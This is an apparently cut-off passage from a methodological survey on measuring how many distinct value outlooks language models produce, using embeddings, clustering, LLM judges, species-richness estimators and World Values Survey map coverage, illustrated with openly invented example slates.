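Embeddings have matched human judgments much better when people compared whole sets of ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of AI agents write research proposals together, and calculated Vendi Scores from the cosine similarities between proposals. They showed pairs of proposal sets to five PhD students in AI and asked which set had the more diverse ideas. The Vendi Score agreed with the majority of the students in 87% of cases, and mean pairwise distance agreed in 81%.

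This is good evidence for research proposals, but the students were judging differences in problem and method, which are largely matters of topic, and embeddings capture topic well. Every proposal also followed the same template of title, background, hypothesis and method, which Chen and colleagues adopted partly to keep differences of style out of the embeddings. Some of the comparisons were probably easy, since the sets came from differently organised groups whose Vendi Scores ranged from 4.65 to 8.08. In Slate A, by contrast, the settings vary a great deal but the outlook doesn't, so the 87% can't be carried over to it.

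Without a template, wording can distort a comparison considerably. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* gives two examples from a study of ideas for fitness products. Two people used different words to suggest eating more fruit, and their suggestions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. A language model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored 0.71, mostly because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and an app.

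To see how much this matters, the researchers compared 100-idea pools from people and from GPT-4o. They used two embedding methods and three measures that categorized each idea by its fitness goal, the psychological need it met or the form of the product. To make the measures comparable, they divided each gap between people and GPT-4o by the typical spread of the scores. The category measures gave gaps of 5.0 to 6.8, while an embedding method based on average similarity gave 16.4, 2.4 to 3.3 times as large.

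Those figures don't provide a reliable correction factor. The other embedding method, which links ideas whose similarity exceeds a threshold and counts each linked group as one concept, gave a gap of 4.6, smaller than any of the category measures gave. The categories are also imperfect, since a language model assigned them, and the paper does not give a true gap. The human ideas were more diverse on all five measures. So embeddings can probably rank pools of product ideas by diversity when the difference is large, but the measured size of that difference depends heavily on the method.

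### Embeddings trained on values

Some researchers have trained embeddings on values directly. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, used about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled according to moral foundations theory. This psychological theory bases moral judgment on five concerns, each with a virtue and a vice: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and purity/degradation. Training moved the embeddings of tweets with the same labels closer together and those of tweets with different labels further apart.

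Park and colleagues tested their model on held-out tweets and on an independent dictionary of moral words. When they sorted the dictionary's words into ten clusters, 71% of the words belonged to the most common moral category in their cluster, compared with 56% for an off-the-shelf model. The off-the-shelf model's embeddings formed their clearest clusters when there were just two, which fits earlier findings that such embeddings separate things one should do from things one shouldn't. That distinction is little help in comparing the visions in a slate, because they all present something as good.

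Human labels were essential. A version trained on the same tweets without them scored only 45%. Even with labels, topic still affected the distances between embeddings. Tweets about care and tweets about purity were unexpectedly close together, and Park and colleagues found that both often contained the word "god", particularly in messages about relief after Hurricane Sandy.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of values with an embedding space called HIVES. It combines moral foundations with a list of duties, a list of rights and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which include hedonism, achievement, benevolence and security. Each theory forms a tree in which broad values branch into narrower ones. A panel of seven language models assigned texts to branches, and people settled the cases the panel couldn't.

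The first stage of training then moved texts closer together if they shared a branch and a direction, meaning that both supported the value or both opposed it. The second stage aligned the theories using 274 shared reference points, such as helping others or restricting someone's freedom. Without this step, similar ideas from two theories could end up far apart.

Kim and colleagues tested whether texts that share more of a branch also have more similar embeddings. HIVES ordered pairs correctly over 20% more often than either the general model it was built on or UniVaR, an earlier embedding space for values, and its similarities tracked shared labels over 50% better. This shows that HIVES learned the hierarchy, but not that people would find two texts with close embeddings similar in their values. The human study in *VALUEFLOW* doesn't address that question, because it tested a separate score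 for how strongly a text expresses a value.

For slates, embeddings like HIVES look more promising than general ones. Hedonism and achievement are separate values in Schwartz's theory, so the first and last visions in slate B should end up well apart. But the labels only mark which values a text invokes, and an outlook also includes reasons. One vision might prize friendship for its own sake and another only for the pleasure it brings. Both would probably be labeled with benevolence, and the second might also be labeled with hedonism if its text mentioned pleasure clearly enough. No published test has examined whether any of these embeddings can separate such visions.

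### Rescoring the two slates

The split into preference and nuisance shows how slates A and B could have received their misleading similarities of 0.4 and 0.8. Suppose that values account for a fifth of each embedding's squared length, and setting and wording for the rest. Two visions in slate A have very similar values (0.9) but little in common on the surface (0.275). Two visions in slate B have quite different values (0.2) and nearly identical wording (0.95). These figures are invented, like the originals, and they combine as follows:

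Slate A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.275 = 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40

Slate B: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.04 + 0.76 = 0.80

If a researcher could discard the surface directions completely, the similarities would be 0.9 for slate A and 0.2 for slate B.

| Score | Slate A, full embedding | Slate B, full embedding | Slate A, values only | Slate B, values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
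| Minimum-spanning-tree length | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 2 | 1.82 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 2.50 |
| Vendi Score | 3.26 | 1.80 | 1.42 | 3.79 |

The ranking reverses on every score. The Vendi Score is now equivalent to 1.42 wholly different visions for slate A and 3.79 for slate B, which is close to what a reader would expect. Changing the formula could not have reversed the ranking, because all pairs within a slate have the same similarity here and any reasonable formula rates the slate with the lower similarity as more diverse.

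The reversal also holds if readers disagree somewhat about the exact similarities. A reader who thinks that the mountain farm's emphasis on nature matters might lower slate A's similarity to 0.7, which is still far above slate B's 0.2. Another might think that enjoying one's days and getting what one wants are related, but raising that pair's similarity to 0.5 would lower slate B's mean distance only from 0.8 to 0.75.

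A partial fix is less reliable. If retraining halved the weight of setting and wording, slate A's similarity would be (0.18 + 0.11)/0.6 = 0.48 and slate B's would be (0.04 + 0.38)/0.6 = 0.70. Dividing by 0.6 keeps each vision's similarity to itself at 1. Slate A would still look more diverse, and with these figures the ranking wouldn't change until the weight fell to about a quarter of its original value. An embedding model could therefore improve a lot on hard triplets and still rank two slates in the wrong order.

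A template like the one Chen and colleagues used may solve this with less work. A language model would first rewrite every vision in both slates as a single sentence of the form "Life is good because...". This would remove the boats and space stations from slate A's visions and raise their surface similarity to about 0.95, the same as slate B's. The overall similarity would then be 0.94 for slate A and 0.80 for slate B, and the Vendi Scores would be 1.26 and 1.80. The ranking would be correct, but slate B's score would still be far below 3.79 because the shared wording makes all the visions look alike. The risk is that the model, which has to decide what each vision's outlook is, may turn an unfamiliar outlook into a more common one.

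Before relying on an embedding, a researcher could test it by adapting the hard triplets to visions. The anchor might be slate A's fishing village, and the match the same slate's orbital station, which has the same outlook in a different setting. The distractor would keep the village, nets and boats, but life there would be good because the crews obey God. A suitable embedding should place the anchor closer to the match than to the distractor. People would need to confirm that each rewritten vision keeps or changes the outlook as intended, but a few hundred such triplets would show whether a model's distances track outlook or setting.

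## How many distinct outlooks does a slate contain?

A count of outlooks is easier to interpret than a Vendi Score. If a researcher reports that ten visions contain four outlooks and lists which visions belong to each, a reader can check the grouping by eye. But counting requires deciding whether two visions share an outlook, even though similarity comes in degrees. Methods for deciding this come mostly from studies of metaphors, opinions, everyday requests and factual claims.

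### Clustering

In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses a number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It finds k groups whatever the data look like, so researchers usually try several values of k and compare silhouette scores. For one text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its group and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group:

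Silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means the text fits its group well. A text alone in its group scores 0 by convention. The researcher keeps the k with the highest average score.

This procedure can't give the right answer for slate A or slate B. It needs at least two groups, so it can't find that slate A has one outlook. Slate B should have four groups of one vision each, but then every silhouette is 0. Suppose pleasure and getting what one wants are 0.5 apart, while all other pairs in slate B are 0.8 apart. Merging those two visions gives each a silhouette of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 0.375 and raises the slate's average from 0 to 0.19, so three groups score higher than four. The procedure makes more sense for pools of several hundred visions.

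Density-based methods such as DBSCAN and HDBSCAN group texts that lie close together and treat the rest as noise. They don't need the number of clusters, k, to be set in advance, but HDBSCAN needs a minimum cluster size, and DBSCAN has similar settings. Treating texts as noise is a serious problem for a study of outlooks, because an outlook that appears in only one vision will usually be labelled noise.

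For a short slate, linking visions whose similarity is above a threshold works better. The table uses the values-only similarities, with two adjustments. Slate A's similarity is 0.9, lowered to 0.7 for the mountain farm, and slate B's is 0.2, raised to 0.5 between pleasure and getting what one wants.

| Threshold | Outlooks in slate A | Outlooks in slate B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
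| 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 4 |

At a threshold of 0.95 the two slates tie, and only thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 give slate B four outlooks and slate A one or two. Linking also creates chains. A vision of pleasure may resemble one of getting what one wants, which may resemble one of choosing one's own way of life. All three then fall into one group, even if the first and third are far apart.

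### Metaphors for time

The best-known cluster count for language models comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time", collected 50 responses from each, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. Most of the 1,250 responses fell into a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The paper's current caption more cautiously describes these as two visually prominent regions of the plot.

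Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity on 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average. Combining several models may therefore add less variety to a slate than one would hope.

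The finding of two clusters has not held up well. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data that the original team had shared, consisting of 2,150 time metaphors from 43 open-weight models. A two-dimensional plot kept only 18% to 19% of the variation in the metaphors' embeddings. In the main analysis, a statistical mixture model found 42 clusters, HDBSCAN found five and a graph-based method suggested four. Some coarser settings did return exactly two.

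They also collected 750 metaphors on each of twelve topics from 15 mostly newer models. When they raised HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 to 50, the median number of clusters per topic fell from 32.5 to 4. A researcher could report almost any number of clusters in that range and still describe the method accurately.

To count ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original team's responses and weaving in 3.3%. In the newer pool, a river appeared in 80.5%, a sculptor in 18.4% and a pickpocket in 16.4%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. Both pools are concentrated on one dominant idea, but they also contain many rare ones.

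Even this count depends on whether it includes responses that list several options. The newer pool has an effective number of 6.23 comparisons, or 1.86 without the responses that listed several metaphors for the user to pick from. A vision that mentions three ways of life before settling on one could affect a slate's count in the same way.

In the reanalysis, pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and at least a fifth of them exceeded 0.8. The original team's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real effect remains. The visions in a slate also all answer one prompt, so a threshold of 0.7 on a general embedding model could easily merge rival outlooks.

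### Training a classifier to recognise equivalent answers

Another approach is to judge whether the two texts in each pair are equivalent. In *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), two responses are functionally equivalent unless a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent under this definition.

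The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model responses by hand and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them. The trained model agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100 pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix.

The distinct-k score is the number of groups among k responses. The program takes the responses in order and compares each one with a random member of every existing group. A response joins the first group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none.

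Zhang, Diddee and colleagues drew ten responses from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 prompts, which included requests for a riddle, an African capital and the best car to buy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct responses out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Smaller models often scored higher. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had the highest score, 6.74. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and few of the prompts have much to do with values.

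A classifier with 79% accuracy would distort the count substantially. Suppose it gets one pair in five wrong, at random. With the distinct-k procedure, a slate of four different outlooks would score 3.1 on average, and four versions of one outlook would score 1.5. The gap between the two slates would shrink from 3 to 1.6. Longer slates of different outlooks would be undercounted more because each vision has more chances of a false match. Ten different outlooks would score only about 5.5.

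The definition can also make the groups depend on the order in which the program reads the visions. This happens when a reader would gain little from reading vision B after vision A, and little from C after B, but a good deal from C after A.

### An equivalence rule for conceptions of the good

What counts as a useful difference varies with the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight categories, each with its own rule for when two answers differ. Two answers to a maths problem differ if they use different strategies, even though they reach the same result. Two pieces of creative writing differ if they have different creative elements, such as plot, genre or setting, and two pieces of advice differ if they express different views or perspectives.

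They tested these rules with 22 people and 105 pairs of responses. Half of the participants judged whether the responses in each pair were meaningfully different, without seeing the rules. The judgments of LLMs given the relevant rule correlated with the majority judgment of these participants at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier. On advice and opinions, the category closest to conceptions of the good, the LLM judges agreed with the majority on every pair, but there were only 15. Correlations were lower on creative writing, at 0.67 to 0.87, and people also agreed with one another less often there.

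A request for visions of a good society could fall into either of those categories. Under the creative-writing rule, slate A has four different visions because it has four settings. Under the rule for advice and opinions, it probably has one. A judge therefore needs a rule written for outlooks. Using Rawls's definition, two visions could count as the same outlook if they meet three conditions:

1. They treat the same things as good for their own sake.
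2. They give the same reasons why those things are good.
3. They rank those goods in the same order, or both leave the order open.

Surface variation doesn't count, and neither do differences in institutions alone.

The rule gives slate B four outlooks. It also separates the two women who look after their fathers, and the two visions that value friendship for different reasons. The result for slate A depends on the third condition. If the mountain farm vision ranks wild meadows above its other goods and the remaining visions don't rank theirs, slate A has two outlooks. A researcher who wants a coarser count can drop the third condition, which leaves slate A with one outlook.

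All three conditions require sameness, not just enough similarity. So if one vision matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third, and the order in which the visions are read doesn't matter. People will still disagree about whether two reasons are the same, especially when the reasons are unstated.

### Having a model sort the slate

A language model can read the whole slate and sort it in one step instead of judging pairs. This avoids contradictory verdicts on different pairs, but models of the GPT-4o generation were poor at counting viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debate website Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. Twelve models then read texts that each joined several of these passages, and counted the distinct opinions in each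 text. The right answer was the number of original opinions behind the passages.

The best model gave the exact number of distinct opinions for 36.2% of the 500 texts, compared with 44% for people and 29.2% for GPT-4o. All twelve models failed on 47 texts. Of their answers on those texts, 71.5% were too high and 24.6% were too low. In one text, eight passages expressed four opinions, and four of the passages made the same point about schools enforcing conformity. Nie and colleagues suggest that models mistake differences in style and wording for differences of opinion. A judge with that tendency would count too many outlooks in slate A.

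Counting opinions is difficult partly because the boundaries between them are unclear. Kialo lists the claim that trophy hunting helps conservation separately from the claim that it benefits local communities, and a comment might easily make both. People's counts were off by about one opinion on average, as were those of the best models. The tested models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones may well count better.

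It probably also helps to have the judge record how it groups responses, rather than give only a total. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read the metaphors in batches and add a new label whenever a response compared time to something new. Separate instances then checked proposals to merge labels. This step combined "scroll" with "book" but kept "ocean" and "tide" apart. When another instance labelled 100 responses from each pool without seeing the list, its main label matched the existing labels for all 100 responses in one pool and 96 in the other, after allowing for synonyms.

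The LLM judge could list each vision's goods, reasons and ranking before grouping the visions, so that a person can check each entry against the text. Outlooks will be harder to label than metaphors because a vision may never state its reasons, whereas a text that uses a river as a metaphor mentions the river. The judge's count also becomes less reliable once a model is [rewarded for raising it](#).

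### One request or ten

The number of outlooks also depends on how the researcher collects the visions. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (2025) distinguishes three methods. In parallel sampling, the researcher sends the same prompt in several separate requests. In enumeration, the researcher asks for all the responses in one request. In iterative sampling, the researcher repeatedly asks the model to add a new response to a list.

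Models tend to produce a greater number of distinct answers when they can see their earlier ones. *NoveltyBench* compared three models with eight people, who were the paper's own authors, on 100 of its prompts. The models gave fewer distinct answers than the people when each answer came from a separate request, but roughly matched them when each new request included the earlier answers and asked for a different one. A general instruction to give unique answers made little difference.

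Jain and colleagues found that it also helps to say what kind of difference is wanted. On open-ended tasks, GPT-4o gave the most distinct answers when they asked for five responses in a single request and explained how the responses should differ. For a slate, that would mean asking for visions that differ about what is good and why.

Asking a model for one vision ten times measures something different from asking it once for ten visions. Separate requests show how often the model returns to each outlook by default, which matters if thousands of people each ask for one vision. A single request shows which outlooks the model produces when prompted to vary its answers, which is what someone who wants a slate will receive. If a study mixes the two designs, readers can't tell whether one model is more diverse than another or was only asked differently.

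### Outlooks that have not appeared yet

Suppose ten separate requests return one outlook seven times and three others once each. The model can produce at least four outlooks, but another ten requests might reveal more. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings.

Their usual solution relies on the species seen only once. As *A New Estimator for the Number of Species in a Population* (2008) explains, these are likely to be a random selection from the many rare species, most of which nobody has seen yet. If s of the n visions have an outlook that appears only once, then:

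Completeness of the sample = 1 − s/n

Ecologists call this quantity coverage, but it does not measure coverage of an outside reference set. In the example it is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, so there is roughly a 30% chance that the next request will return a new outlook. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes how to estimate the total from it, which here gives 4/0.7 = 5.7 outlooks. If every vision has a different outlook, completeness is 0 and the estimate is undefined. Four separate requests that together returned slate B therefore could not be used to estimate how many more outlooks the model could produce.

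Rarefaction makes samples of different sizes comparable by shrinking the larger one. A random five of the ten visions above would always include the common outlook and would include each of the three rare ones half the time, for an average of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 outlooks. Another model that returned three outlooks in five requests would therefore score slightly higher, even though this one returned four in ten.

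*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) is the largest application of these methods to language models, and measures the diversity of factual claims. The researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts about each of 155 topics, then had another model break the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. They grouped claims that logically implied each other. Because a claim could join a group by matching only one of its members, they then used DBSCAN to split the larger groups.

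Wright and colleagues then calculated the Hill number of order 1 on samples of equal completeness. Samples of equal size would understate the differences between models, because a sample large enough to capture most of a less diverse model's claims on a topic still misses many of a more diverse model's. They estimated the completeness of each model's sample with a version of the formula above that also uses the groups seen twice, and cut every sample down to the lowest completeness that any model had reached on that topic.

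Models from 2025 were generally more diverse than those from late 2022, which counts against the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, as in *NoveltyBench*, and access to search results increased diversity. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 pages of a Google search. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the gap was at least 18.7% even for GPT-5, the most diverse model. This figure is a minimum because the search results were usually a less complete sample than the models' responses, and a fuller sample would have widened the gap.

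The sampling method would work for visions, but a researcher counting outlooks has to keep each vision whole instead of breaking it into claims. Otherwise slate A would yield claims about four separate goods and tie with slate B at 4, as it did when each named good counted as an attribute.

The formula for completeness also assumes independent samples, which the ten visions from a single request are not. A model that avoids repeating itself will produce many outlooks that appear only once, whether or not it could produce others. It is better to send the request for ten visions many times, in separate conversations, and count the outlooks that appear in only one slate. If twenty slates contain five distinct outlooks each, there are 100 appearances in total. If eight outlooks appear in only one slate, completeness is about 1 − 8/100 = 0.92, so about 8% of the outlooks in another slate would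 be new.

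## How much of the World Values Survey's range does a slate cover?

A slate can contain several distinct outlooks and still miss the ones that most people hold. Checking for this requires a reference set, and studies of language models often use the World Values Survey. Since 1981, its interviewers have asked representative national samples about religion, family, politics, trust and other topics. The seven waves up to 2022 reached more than 120 countries, according to the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps*, and an eighth is under way. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) dates the seventh wave, which several of the studies below use, to between 2017 and 2021, so its respondents gave their answers at least five years ago.

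### The map and its ten questions

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map whose axes are the two dimensions that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used to score answers to everyday requests. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis, from traditional to secular-rational values, measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The horizontal axis, from survival to self-expression values, measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

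Ten questions determine a person's position. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) lists them with their loadings. A loading measures how closely answers to a question follow the axis, from near 0 for little relation to near 1 for a close one.

| Answer | Moves a person towards | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Traditional | 0.70 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination | Traditional | 0.61 |
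| Abortion is never justifiable | Traditional | 0.61 |
| I am very proud of my nationality | Traditional | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority would be good | Traditional | 0.51 |
| Economic and physical security matter more than self-expression and quality of life | Survival | 0.59 |
| I am not very happy | Survival | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | Survival | 0.58 |
| I would never sign a petition | Survival | 0.54 |
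| You need to be very careful in dealing with people | Survival | 0.44 |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe how to place a country:

1. Standardise each answer by subtracting the average for that question and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the two directions along which people's answers vary together the most, and rotate them so that each question counts mainly towards one axis.
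3. Give each person a score on both directions and rescale the scores. The horizontal position is 1.81 × the first score + 0.38, and the vertical position is 1.61 × the second score − 0.01.
4. Average the positions of everyone surveyed in the country in one year, then average over the years.

Tao and colleagues applied these steps to 393,536 sets of answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and placed 107 countries and territories.

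### How to place a vision

The simplest way to place a vision is to have a coder, either a person or a language model, read it and answer the ten survey questions as an advocate of the vision would. The researcher then standardises the answers with the survey's averages and applies the same weights.

For the town in slate B that obeys God, the coder would put the importance of God at 10 out of 10 and probably choose faith and obedience as qualities for children to learn. But the vision doesn't indicate whether its advocate trusts strangers or would sign a petition. If the coder leaves those answers at the survey average, the vision moves towards the middle of the map. If the coder guesses, the position partly reflects the coder's stereotypes about religious people.

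Another way is to test the text directly with a classifier. Benkler, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, did this for the five questions behind the vertical axis. They turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "God is very important in my life" and "God is irrelevant to my life." Their classifier compares a text with a statement and returns 1 if the text supports it, which they call resonance, −1 if the two conflict and 0 if the text is neutral. The position is then:

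Vertical position = sum over questions of ½ × loading × (result for the secular statement − result for the traditional statement)

The town that obeys God supports the traditional statement about God and conflicts with the secular one, which contributes ½ × 0.70 × (−1 − 1) = −0.70 to its position. If the text is neutral on the other four questions, its final position is also −0.70, on a scale from −3.03 (fully traditional) to 3.03 (fully secular).

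Both statements are necessary because each is so extreme that even "God is moderately important to me" conflicts with it. With only the traditional statement, that conflict would move the text 0.70 towards the secular end, and with only the secular one it would move the text 0.70 towards the traditional end. Using both cancels out these errors.

The classifier itself may be good enough for this purpose. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) trained a later version that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a test set of texts paired with value statements, but only 0.71 to 0.78 on stances in tweets. They trained it on paragraph-length texts, which are about as long as a vision.

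A more serious problem is that most visions don't address the five questions at all. A perfect classifier would probably return 0 throughout for the other three visions in slate B and for all of slate A, so seven of the eight visions would share one position. Survey respondents score 0 when their answers are middling or mixed, but a text can also score 0 because it discusses other subjects. It would be better to record unanswered questions as missing and report how many each vision answers.

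This may have affected Benkler and colleagues' results. They had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, play people of eight nationalities, six ages and two sexes, and asked each persona which beliefs, practices or aspirations were fundamental to its life. That is close to asking for a conception of the good. The answers' positions were noticeably more concentrated than those of real respondents, and for most groups they were also more traditional. Some of that concentration could come from answers that didn't mention abortion or authority.

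### From positions to coverage

Once the visions and the respondents are on the same map, a respondent counts as covered if at least one vision lies within a chosen distance, or radius:

Coverage = respondents within the radius of at least one vision ÷ all respondents

The table gives an invented example with five groups of respondents. Coordinates list the horizontal position first, then the vertical. All four visions in slate A are at (1.5, 0.5). In slate B, obedience to God is at (−0.5, −1.5), pleasure and getting what one wants are both at (1, 0.5), and developing the highest abilities is at (0.5, 1).

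| Group | Position | Share of respondents | Distance to nearest vision in slate A | Distance to nearest vision in slate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1.5) | 30% | 3.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 20% | 2.55 | 1.50 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 20% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 10% | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 5 | (1.5, 1) | 20% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

With a radius of 1, slate A covers group 5, or 20% of respondents, and slate B covers groups 1 and 5, or 50%. Four better-placed visions could have covered everyone, because a vision at (0.5, −0.5) would reach both groups 3 and 4. That maximum is worth reporting next to the score because it shows how much of the shortfall comes from the placement of the visions rather than the length of the slate.

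Coverage depends heavily on the radius. At 1.6, slate A covers 50% of people and slate B covers everyone. For a sense of scale, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on the map. A researcher could also ask people how far apart two visions have to be before they seem to express different values, or report coverage at several radii.

Coverage can also be measured by counting regions of the map instead of respondents. If each group above is a region, slate A covers one in five regions and slate B covers two in five. Counting regions stops a large group from dominating the score, but an almost empty region then counts as much as a crowded one.

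Even a count of respondents needs weights, because the survey's samples aren't proportional to population. The wave 7 data that *ACE-Align* (2026) uses include 1,000 respondents from Chile and 1,692 from India. Without weights, a person in Chile would count roughly 40 times as much as a person in India.

### Where models land on the map

In the best-known early work with the map, Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions and told each one to answer as "an average human being" or a similarly worded persona. All five were on the self-expression side, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African-Islamic ones.

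They then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the real country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the instruction increased the distance for more than a quarter of countries. The distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, as if the model had exaggerated what is distinctive about Finns. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the method with open-weight models and similarly found improvement on average but failure for some countries.

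These models are old, and none of them wrote a vision. Still, the results suggest that a model's default answers may all come from one corner of the map, which is a reason to name the missing part when asking for a slate. Naming a country might not be enough. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which used a different set of six cultural dimensions, found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every dimension.

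### How diverse are groups of cultural personas?

*Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured that bunching with a much larger part of the survey. It used 223 of the 260 value questions in wave 7, leaving out those about details of daily life, and covered 19 countries. The main experiment ran systems of five agents, one each for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, on each of 18 models. Each agent was a language model told to answer as a respondent from its country, according to that culture's typical values.

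The distance between two agents depends on how far apart their answers are on each question's scale:

Distance = √(sum over questions of (xₖ − yₖ)²) ÷ √(sum over questions of Δₖ²)

Here xₖ and yₖ are the two agents' answers to question k, and Δₖ is the largest possible gap between answers, which is 3 on a four-point scale. If one agent answers three four-point questions with 1, 2, 4 and the other with 1, 4, 3, the distance between them is √5 ÷ √27 = 0.43, or 43 on the 0–100 scale that Xu and colleagues use for their results. They define pairwise diversity as the mean distance between pairs of agents, and structural diversity as the length of the minimum spanning tree divided by its number of links.

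For the human reference, they replaced each agent's answers with the most common answer to each question in that country.

| Five-agent system | Pairwise diversity | Structural diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 44.07 | 39.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest of 18) | 36.12 | 29.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 | 22.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.06 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (lowest of 18) | 20.44 | 16.19 |

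None of the 18 systems reached the human reference on either measure, and newer models weren't reliably more diverse. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 mini, which had a pairwise diversity of 31.43.

Some of the models' diversity is also noise from random sampling. When Xu and colleagues made all five agents Chinese, the agents still disagreed because of it. This noise ranges from 6.98 to 15.21 in the main text, while the appendix lists pairwise scores from 4.57 to 15.21 and structural scores from 3.83 to 14.28. If the noise in different agents' answers is independent, it adds to the squares of the distances, so removing noise of 15.21 would lower a main result of 36.12 to about 33. Subtracting the noise directly would wrongly lower it to about 21.

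The human reference of 44.07 could be too high because it compares countries by their most common answers. Suppose 51% of one country choose the first option and 49% the last, and another country splits the other way. The two countries hardly differ, but their most common answers are as far apart as possible. Xu and colleagues also accept that setting one model response against the majority of a large sample may affect the comparison.

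They also measured alignment, which is 1 minus the distance between an agent's answers and its country's most common ones, averaged over the agents. Across the 18 systems, alignment and pairwise diversity had a correlation of −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Grok 3's agents were close to their countries' answers but also to one another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's were more diverse and less accurate. A researcher who checks only whether each persona is realistic could therefore miss that the whole set is too uniform.

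Changing the make-up of the systems helped only a little. Xu and colleagues tried all 1.89 million assignments of the 18 models to the five agents, and the best mixture was 1.65 points more diverse than the best single model. They also tested every set of five countries from the 19 with three recent models, and the highest scores were between 29.2 and 35.5. In a separate exercise, agents voted on how to spend a public budget. The more diverse systems spread their votes over more kinds of project, but they also represented different countries, so the diversity may not have caused the spread.

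Letting the agents see one another's answers before replying lowered diversity by 1.27 points on average. Zhang, Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model covers more values when it writes four answers together. The instructions probably explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues asked for diverse values, while Xu and colleagues only told agents that they could consider the other answers.

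All of these scores come from personas answering a questionnaire, and no agent wrote a vision of a good life or society. To score a slate this way, a coder would answer the 223 questions for each vision. Xu and colleagues' algorithm compares two agents only on the questions both answered, so it can handle visions that leave many questions unanswered. The distance between two visions might then depend on only a few questions, so the researcher should report how many. The definition of coverage could also use this distance instead of distance on the map, with individual respondents as the reference set.

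### Can a model's answers be trusted?

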